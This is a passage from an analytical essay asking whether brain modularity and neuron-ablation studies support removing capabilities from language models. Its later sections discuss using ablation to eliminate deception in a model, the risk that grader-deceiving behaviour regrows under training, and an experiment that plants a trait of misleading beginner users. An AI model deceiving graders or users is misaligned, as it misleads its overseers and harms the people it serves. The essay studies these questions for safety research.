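The ablations are strong evidence for modularity in the functional sense, at least between language and reasoning. The separation is also visible in individual neurons, whereas Saha and colleagues had to look for it in subspaces in some of their networks.

The four domains overlap in space. These models lack the spatial layout of a topographic model, so a neuron's only real location is its layer, and the neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Only language also has many neurons in the early layers. Removing a layer would therefore affect every domain.

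Han and colleagues compared lists of each domain's neurons but did not test whether the neurons in each domain are densely connected. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports Q or any other measure of the weights between neurons, so nobody yet knows whether the models have anything like the strong interconnections that Fedorenko and colleagues describe in the brain's language network.

The researchers did not test encapsulation either. The small drops across domains show that answers in one domain rarely depend on another domain's neurons, but information could still pass between domains, and the researchers expect it to. Their example is predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel, which may require logic to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning to find a motive, and physics to work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. They suggest using language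 models to study how such systems pass information to one another, which is hard to observe in a brain.

### Other searches for brain-like parts

An earlier study, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), borrowed its method from neuroscience. Researchers find a person's language network by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. The study gave language models the same kinds of material and picked out the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences. Setting these units to zero badly damaged the language abilities of all ten models tested. One model, asked to continue "The quick brown fox" with these units zeroed, repeated the word "fool". It still gave its usual ending when the same number of randomly chosen units were zeroed instead.

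The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. Units chosen with a test for the multiple demand network mattered more than random units for difficult mathematics in only three of ten models, and units chosen with a theory of mind test mattered more for social reasoning in only four. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the theory of mind test used only ten stories of each kind, so the researchers may have missed some units. Han and colleagues got clearer results with larger models and many more examples, but language was again the easiest ability to separate.

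The two studies disagree about whether a model can do other tasks when its language units are disrupted. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task given in words. In Han and colleagues' experiment, disrupting the language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point. The results probably differ because the two teams disrupted different kinds of units. Units that respond more to sentences than to made-up words may be needed for reading any question, while the model uses Han and colleagues' neurons to choose between options such as "is" and "are". An engineer who read only Han and colleagues' later study might think that language can be removed from a model without affecting its reasoning.

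Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that the earlier ablations found a language network. Some units in language models have activity up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, and interfering with them can ruin a model's performance on everything. They suspect that AlKhamissi and colleagues' method selected such units. The concern is reasonable, but the method ranked units by a t-value, which divides the difference in activity by its variability. Multiplying a unit's activity by 20 would leave its t-value unchanged, so high activity alone would not get a unit selected. Removing equally active units that don't prefer sentences would be a better control than removing random ones.

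Hanna and colleagues' study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tests an idea from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). The 2023 paper distinguishes formal competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story). It argues that models will need to keep the two separate, as the brain does, to use language well in real life.

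Hanna and colleagues looked for the circuits behind five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. If a model had one language network like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap a lot with one another and very little with those for functional tasks. But the median overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks and 0.11 between formal and functional ones. Every circuit also included all of the model's feed-forward layers, which the researchers call a shared backbone.

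They found a clearer division when they tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. On a scale where 0 means the circuit is no help and 1 means it does as well as the full model, the median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction, between formal and functional tasks. The formal tasks also formed their own cluster. But a score of 0.11 means a circuit for one formal task usually can't do another, so this is weak evidence of a single language system.

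Han and colleagues report much more overlap among language tasks, at 9.9%, compared with 1.0% between language and other domains. The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference from Hanna and colleagues' results. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement, such as matching a noun to "this" or "these", compared with two of Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) studied 67 features of English grammar in seven models and found that different types of agreement use the same units. Han and colleagues also object that the "functional" category groups abilities that depend on different brain networks, so we shouldn't expect those tasks to share circuits.

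Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, derived their categories from the data. They recorded how active each neuron was on many different requests in three Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. An algorithm then sorted the neurons and requests into paired groups, with each group of neurons especially active on its paired requests. The groups had recognizable subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 15 groups in the largest model, a simple classifier using the groups' average activity identified the type of request 82% of the time, compared with 71% to 79% for groups from standard methods.

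These modules are "decoupled" because the algorithm must put every neuron in exactly one group, even if every neuron serves several functions. Yu and colleagues also chose the number of groups, and the single writing module they found with 10 groups became three with 20. They report a "clear function spatial arrangement", in which related modules lie close together, but those positions are in a plot of the neurons, not in the model itself. They didn't remove any neurons, so the study shows which neurons are active together but not what the model would lose without them.

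The method for choosing neurons can also change the result. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models, and scored them by multiplying activity by a gradient, much as attribution patching does. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English more than Chinese in only five. Which language could be separated, and how cleanly, depended on the measure of importance. Han and colleagues varied the number of neurons and the type of ablation, but always chose the neurons by attribution patching.

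### Does a shared result reveal a general principle?

Han and colleagues conclude more broadly that if language models and brains ended up with the same division of labor, it may be a general feature of intelligent systems. Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation separately, which suggests that it is a good solution to a problem they both faced. Brains and language models also developed separately, brains through evolution and models through gradient descent (the repeated adjustment of weights to reduce errors).

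If the argument is sound, we should expect future systems that face the same mix of problems to develop separate parts for them, even if their designs are quite different. Evidence from brains alone can't support this prediction, because the division might come from something peculiar to living tissue, such as the need to save energy. Active neurons use a lot of energy, and giving each kind of task its own neurons means that fewer have to be active at once. Language model training has no such energy constraint. Han and colleagues suggest instead that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another and keep new learning in one domain from damaging another, but they did not test this explanation.

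The first difficulty is that we don't know how close the similarity is. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 46 tasks have never been tried on people in a scanner. They assigned these tasks to domains according to what neuroscientists generally believe about each network. They counted judging whether an action is socially appropriate, for example, as a theory of mind task. For such tasks, the models match a prediction about the brain, not a measurement of it. Han and colleagues also chose tasks to represent four domains and set the algorithm to find four clusters. Yu and colleagues' less constrained search found modules that look more like school subjects.

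A more serious difficulty is that the models learned from human writing, so they may not have developed a brain-like division independently. People write about algebra in textbooks and about their friends' feelings in novels and messages, and a model could develop separate neurons for these subjects because they appear in different kinds of text. If people separate them partly because of how their brains are organized, the models learned the division from us. The six models also aren't independent of one another, since all of them are transformers trained to predict human text.

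Both brains and artificial vision networks develop edge detection, which Futrell (2026) attributes to the function of vision, the statistics of images, and general principles of efficient processing. Any of these three kinds of cause could also explain why language models separate arithmetic from social reasoning, and Han and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between them. AlKhamissi and colleagues also leave open whether the training data or the training objective produces specialized units.

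The result is still informative even though the models learned from human text. The text doesn't specify which neurons should do what, and a model could in principle have used the same ones for everything. Arithmetic and friendship also differ in ways that have nothing to do with brains, and any system that learned about both might benefit from treating them separately. The point about energy still holds too, because the models specialized without having to save energy. But the shared text does undermine the claim that two independent processes reached the same organization.

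The contrast between evolution and training is also less sharp than it looks. Computer code is too recent for the brain to have evolved a place for it, so programmers must acquire the brain organization that handles code by learning, largely from what other people wrote.

To test the influence of the text, researchers could train a model on writing that mixes subjects, for example by putting all the arithmetic in stories about people's feelings. If the model still used different neurons for arithmetic and feelings, the separation of subjects in human writing would be a much less plausible explanation for that division.

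## Can the argument from brains to decomposable AI be repaired?

Moving from one sense of "modular" to another is a problem only if the conclusion needs a sense that the evidence doesn't support. The sense it needs depends on what someone wants to do with an AI system's parts, such as find a capability, remove it, change it without side effects, or put a bound on what a part can do.

| Aim | What has to be true | Sense it needs | Senses it doesn't need |
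|---|---|---|---|
| Find a capability | Disabling some units or some subspace hurts this capability more than others | A weak form of the functional sense | Spatial, connectivity, encapsulation |
| Remove a capability | The same intervention spares everything people want to keep | One half of a double dissociation | Spatial, connectivity, encapsulation |
| Change a capability without side effects | One process can change while the others stay the same | Separate modifiability | Spatial, connectivity |
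| Bound what a part can do | Nothing affects the part except its known inputs and its own store of information | Encapsulation | Spatial, connectivity, functional |

None of these aims requires modularity in the spatial or the connectivity sense. An engineer can disable a thousand scattered units as easily as a thousand adjacent ones, whereas a surgeon can't easily remove scattered neurons in such numbers. An engineer could still use dense connections to decide where to look.

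Containing a part that might do harm takes more than encapsulation, which limits what reaches the part but not what it sends out. Engineers would also have to know how the part's output can affect the rest of the system.

### Making "decomposable" exact

So far, "decomposable" has meant that people can handle a system's parts "largely" one at a time, but "largely" is vague. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gives a way to quantify it. He calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. Each part then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregates, such as their averages.

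Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, while the whole building takes days. Here is a smaller version with two rooms, A and B, each divided into two cubicles. Each entry is the percentage of the temperature difference between two cubicles that passes from the warmer to the cooler each minute.

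| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A2 | 20 | – | 0 | 0.2 |
| B1 | 0.2 | 0 | – | 20 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.2 | 20 | – |

Suppose A's cubicles start at 40 and 20 degrees, and B's at 20 and 0. After ten minutes, both cubicles in A are at about 29.6 degrees and both in B at about 10.4. The gap between the rooms takes about three hours to halve, and after a day every cubicle is at 20.

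If both of B's cubicles had started 40 degrees hotter, A would be less than one degree warmer after ten minutes but 20 degrees warmer after a day. So someone who needs to know A's temperature to within a degree can ignore B for ten minutes, but not for a day. Similarly, a language model may generate thousands of tokens, and it takes each one as input before generating the next, so a weak influence of one part on another has many chances to build up.

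Weak interactions also don't guarantee weak effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that Simon's 1962 paper leaves out nonlinearity, which can turn small differences into large ones. If room B has a heater that switches on when the room's average temperature passes 10.3 degrees, the leak from A will trigger it within eight minutes. Artificial networks contain many nonlinear steps, and a model's choice of the next word is all or nothing. If we treat the percentages as connection strengths, the two rooms have a Q of 0.49, roughly the level at which Béna and Goodman's modules were only beginning to specialize.

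Simon noticed that some systems have a part that interacts strongly with nearly every other part. Most prices in an economy depend mainly on a few others, but consumption has strong links to most industries, so he had to treat it as an exception. A transformer's residual stream has a similar role.

Simon's table describes interactions between parts, but an engineer also needs to know the effects of interventions. Separate modifiability concerns those effects. It requires one factor, F, to change only process A, and another, G, to change only process B. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, adds that this has to hold generally, so G must not affect A at any level of F.

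When a person listens for a faint tone, making the tone louder should affect how well they can tell it from silence, while paying them more for each tone they detect should affect only how readily they report hearing one. Similarly, an engineer might want to make a model more likely to refuse dangerous requests without changing how well it recognizes them.

Sternberg (2011), in *Modular processes in mind and brain*, also warns against concluding that an effect is absent because it isn't statistically significant. Researchers should decide beforehand how small an effect they will treat as zero, then show that the real effect is probably smaller. Ablation studies can easily neglect this step. An accuracy of 85% measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a study of that size could easily miss a two-point side effect.

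We can combine the two ideas in a table that shows how much each intervention (row) changes each ability (column). A system is then decomposable, for a given set of abilities and running time, if every ability has an intervention that changes it a lot and changes the others by less than an agreed limit.

This is more demanding than a double dissociation for every pair of abilities. Sternberg describes a case with three processes and three factors:

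| | Process A | Process B | Process C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor F | changes | changes | same |
| Factor G | same | changes | changes |
| Factor H | changes | same | changes |

Every pair is separately modifiable. For example, H changes A but not B, and G changes B but not A. But no factor changes just one of the three processes. If A were deception and the other two were abilities worth keeping, each intervention that reduced deception would also damage one of them. If the effects added up, an engineer could cancel the changes to B and C by applying F and H and reversing G. This would require a subtler intervention than ablation, because disabling a unit has no opposite.

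Processes that can be modified separately need not be carried out by separate parts. Kersten (2016), in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*, describes Sternberg's modules as operations that take place over time, not as the things that perform them. Henson (2011) says brain scans can be used to find mental modules only if there is a link from separate processors to separate processes. The same units could carry out one process and then another, so evidence of two processes is not enough to show that there are two sets of units to disable.

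### Could we settle on one sense?

One way to repair the argument is to use "modular" in only one sense. Colombo (2013), in *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate*, recommends the connectivity sense. He objects that nobody has said how closed to outside information a mechanism must be to count as encapsulated, or how many functions it may have and still be specialized. Evolutionary psychologists try to identify specialized mechanisms by working out which problems our ancestors faced, but claims about those problems are hard to test. Measures such as Q are precise, start from brain data, and don't depend on a theory of how brains evolved.

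This would prevent confusion, but it wouldn't help with any of the four aims. Colombo says that asking how modular a brain is differs from asking how functionally differentiated it is. He takes an example from the anthropologist Clark Barrett. If evolution favored larger brains for their processing power, they might have become more modular simply because they grew, without gaining new specializations. Colombo also suggests that it may be a mistake to ask which module a task requires, and that researchers should study how connections change during the task. That may be good advice for neuroscience, but an engineer who wants to delete a capability has to ask which module it requires.

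Stanley and De Brigard also favor network modules, partly because such modules are compatible with neural reuse, the theory that each brain region takes part in many tasks and combines with different regions in each. In *Network modularity as a foundation for neural reuse*, Stanley, Gessell and De Brigard (2019) argue that the evidence usually cited for reuse is insufficient, and that network methods could provide better evidence. Compatibility with reuse is a drawback for engineers, because if a densely connected group can serve many tasks, finding that group doesn't tell them what they would lose by deleting it.

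Separate modifiability fits the engineers' aims much better, but a lot of the familiar evidence about brains doesn't establish it. Neither a map of active regions nor a high Q shows that anyone can change one process without affecting the rest. The modules may also be much smaller than people hope. If most brain circuits serve many tasks, the separately modifiable pieces might be small columns of cortex that help to detect edges or judge depth, not systems for language or vision. Finding thousands of such pieces in an AI system wouldn't tell anyone how to remove its knowledge of chemistry.

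Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition*, define modularity as functional specialization. They argue that a system can lack one of Fodor's features, such as encapsulation, and still be modular. They think it is more useful to ask what a system computes than whether it is modular, since every system in the brain carries out some specific task. This is a sensible program for psychology, but their modules are specialized because natural selection shaped them. To apply the idea to AI, someone would have to show that training has a similar effect.

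Specialization also doesn't imply that people can remove one ability and keep the rest. Barrett and Kurzban point out that reading is too recent to have its own evolved module, so it may use the machinery for recognizing objects. Damage to that machinery would then take away both abilities. They also consider the possibility that practice creates a new module for reading, which could then fail alone. Both possibilities involve specialized machinery, but only in the second could anyone remove reading and keep object recognition.

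Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the long dispute over modularity arose because people were describing the mind at different levels. In their view, Fodor was describing the mind as it seems to its owner, with a central "you" and some processes outside its control. Evolutionary psychologists were describing mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and at that level there is no "you". Pietraszewski and Wertz would still accept the word "modularity" if writers always labelled it "intentional" or "functional".

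Labels would help, but arguments about AI need more than two. The spatial and connectivity senses both describe how a system is physically built, which Pietraszewski and Wertz treat as a third level, so naming the level wouldn't separate them. The label "functional" also wouldn't distinguish a specialized mechanism from one that people can remove separately. Pietraszewski and Wertz compare mental mechanisms to the processes for making chairs and canoes, which differ overall but may use the same hammer and saw, in which case taking away the saw would stop both.

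They also hold that encapsulation, as an intrinsic property of a module, makes sense only if there is a central "you" for the module to be isolated from. The dose converter in the earlier example is a counterexample, because engineers can ask whether any of 20 facts stored elsewhere affects its output without assuming that anyone is in charge of the system.

Using one sense of modularity throughout therefore prevents a shift in meaning but doesn't supply the missing evidence. Someone who adopts the connectivity sense can argue from densely connected groups in brains to densely connected groups in AI systems, but needs a further reason to think the groups can be removed.

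### Do the senses share causes?

People who move from one sense of modularity to another may be inferring the second from the first, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever, rather than confusing the two. If the different kinds of modularity usually have common causes, finding one is evidence for the others.

There are good reasons to expect the brain's functions to be separately modifiable and localized. The vision researcher David Marr argued that a large computation should be split into parts that are as independent as the task allows. Otherwise, as Sternberg quotes him, improving one part requires "many simultaneous compensating changes elsewhere", which is difficult for a designer and for natural selection. Selection should therefore favor functions that can change separately. Such functions exchange relatively little information, so they need few connections between them. Since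 long connections take more space and energy, the units that serve one function should also end up close together.

Sternberg cites two further steps in this argument. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice suggested that physical separation makes it easier for computations to be independent. Cowey added that a process is easier to inhibit without inhibiting others if its neurons lie together, and that short connections help neurons within a processor excite and inhibit one another.

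Some brain studies that Colombo reviews fit this picture. One divided the cortex of six people into 998 regions and found six densely connected modules, each made up of neighboring regions. Another used 45 regions and also found six modules, in areas already known to support abilities such as language, movement, vision and memory. Together with Bertolero and colleagues' results, these studies suggest that the spatial, connectivity and functional senses of modularity tend to coincide in brains.

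A simple calculation shows how much this could justify. Suppose that 30% of some kind of network have functions that people can remove separately. Suppose also that 80% of those networks have densely connected groups, compared with 40% of the others. Finding dense groups in a network then raises the chance that its functions are separable to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46.

That is evidence, though far from proof. But if dense groups are equally common in both kinds of network, the chance stays at 30%. The inference therefore depends on whether the shared causes in brains also operate in the networks in question.

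The most ambitious defense would be to find a cause so general that it affects anything produced by selection or training. The AI Safety Camp team hoped selection theorems would identify one. If AI training met the conditions of such a theorem, the theorem would apply to it directly, without any need to argue that AI systems resemble brains.

Simon gave an early argument of this kind, using the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trying combinations blindly takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, it takes about 500, because the dials can be set one at a time. Simon argued that evolution is similarly much faster when it can build on stable intermediate forms. Complex systems made of parts within parts should then be common, because they are the ones that have had time to evolve.

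In AI training, however, gradient descent estimates at each step how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and then adjusts all the weights together. It can therefore make many of the simultaneous compensating changes that Marr thought difficult. This removes one of the main reasons to expect AI systems to have separate parts. Standard training also has no equivalent of the space and energy that long nerve fibers need.

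Another possible cause of modularity does apply to AI. Learning one skill can damage another, and Han and colleagues suggest that keeping skills in separate neurons prevents this. Developers often train a model in several stages, so there may be some pressure to keep new learning from disrupting old abilities. If this explanation is right, we have some reason to expect functional modularity in AI systems, but no reason to expect a brain-like layout. The senses of modularity that share causes in brains would then have different causes in AI, and a brain's map would be poor evidence about an AI system even if the brain's separate functions were good evidence.

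To repair the argument, a theorem would have to show that certain kinds of training make it possible to remove a capability. Proving that they produce a high Q, which is what the team's experiments measured, wouldn't show this. Researchers would also have to be able to check the theorem's conditions in a real training run. For example, a theorem that requires the environment to have a modular structure would help only if someone could tell whether a trillion words of text has that structure.

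### Writing out the missing premises

If we can't assume shared causes, we can state each link in the argument as a separate premise and name the evidence that would support it.

| Step | Bridging premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From brains to AI | Whatever separates functions in brains also acts on networks during training | Ablations in networks trained with and without that cause |
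| From location to connections | Units that lie together are densely connected | The weights between units in a network whose units have positions |
| From connections to function | Dense groups are the parts whose loss impairs particular abilities | Ablation of groups found from the weights alone, compared with random sets of the same size |
| From skills to traits | Traits such as deception are as separable as skills such as arithmetic | An ablation that reduces the trait and spares the skills it uses |
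| From loss to change | An ability that can be lost alone can also be changed alone | Retraining one part and testing every other ability |
| From loss to encapsulation | A part whose loss impairs one ability isn't affected by the others | Swapping the information held elsewhere and checking the part's output |

No argument needs all of these. A removal argument can leave out location, connections and encapsulation. Here is Ngo's argument rewritten so that every premise uses the functional sense:

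1. In brains, some kinds of damage impair one ability and largely spare the others.
2. The causes of this separation also act on artificial networks during ordinary training.
3. So in a large trained network, some interventions will probably impair one ability and largely spare the others.
4. An unwanted trait, such as deception, is among the things that an intervention can impair while sparing the rest.
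5. Engineers can find that intervention by trying many and testing the network after each one.
6. The intervention can be strong enough to eliminate the trait, and the trait will not return when further training repairs other damage.
7. So engineers can probably eliminate the trait and keep the network's other abilities.

This version no longer depends on a shift in meaning. It also allows interventions on subspaces, so it doesn't assume that each ability has its own neurons. It is still uncertain whether the premises are true. Han and colleagues' ablations support the third premise for skills, without relying on evidence from brains. The fourth is more doubtful, since deception may have no separate mechanism.

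The sixth premise is easy to overlook. *Modularity in cognition* distinguishes the parts of a finished organism from the processes that build them. A single developmental process can produce millions of hair follicles, each a separate part. Similarly, engineers might remove every unit that carries a trait, such as deceiving the grader, but leave in place whatever caused training to produce it. If deception still earns a higher score, further training could rebuild the trait from other units.

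### One experiment for all the steps

Researchers could use a single network to test all these premises except the one about brains, as long as they apply every measure to the same sets of units. They usually choose sets by one method and then test them for one or two other properties. Hod and colleagues, for example, started from clusters and tested their function, while Han and colleagues started from function and didn't measure connections.

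The network should be a language model whose units have positions, and its training should penalize long connections, because a unit's location means little without that penalty. The researchers would train a second copy without the penalty to check whether the results apply to ordinary models. They would also train a trait into both models, such as giving wrong answers to users who say they are beginners, so that they know exactly when the trait should appear. A planted trait may be unusually easy to remove, so they should also study one that the models picked up from ordinary text.

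They would then choose perhaps 300 sets of units, all about the same size. A hundred would be dense groups found from the weights alone, a hundred would be sets that seem to matter for a particular skill or trait, and a hundred would be random. The mixture is important because if every set were densely connected, nobody could tell whether density makes a difference.

Each set would get five scores:

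- how close together its units lie
- how much denser its internal connections are than chance predicts
- how selectively disabling it impairs one skill or trait, compared with a long list of others
- how little the other abilities change when the researchers retrain only this set to alter one ability
- how little its output changes when they keep its proper inputs and replace the information held elsewhere in the network

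The researchers would fix the limits for "little change" in advance and score the sets on new test questions, so that the way a set was chosen didn't guarantee a good result. For the sets that best removed a trait, they would also train the damaged model further and check whether the trait came back.

If the senses of modularity occur together, sets that score high on one measure should tend to score high on the others. The separate correlations would show which steps in the argument are reliable. If density predicted selective damage but not the effects of retraining, engineers could use the weights to find capabilities to delete, but not capabilities they could safely modify. If compact sets were also dense and selective in the first copy but not in the copy without the penalty, the link would depend on the penalty, which ordinary training doesn't impose.
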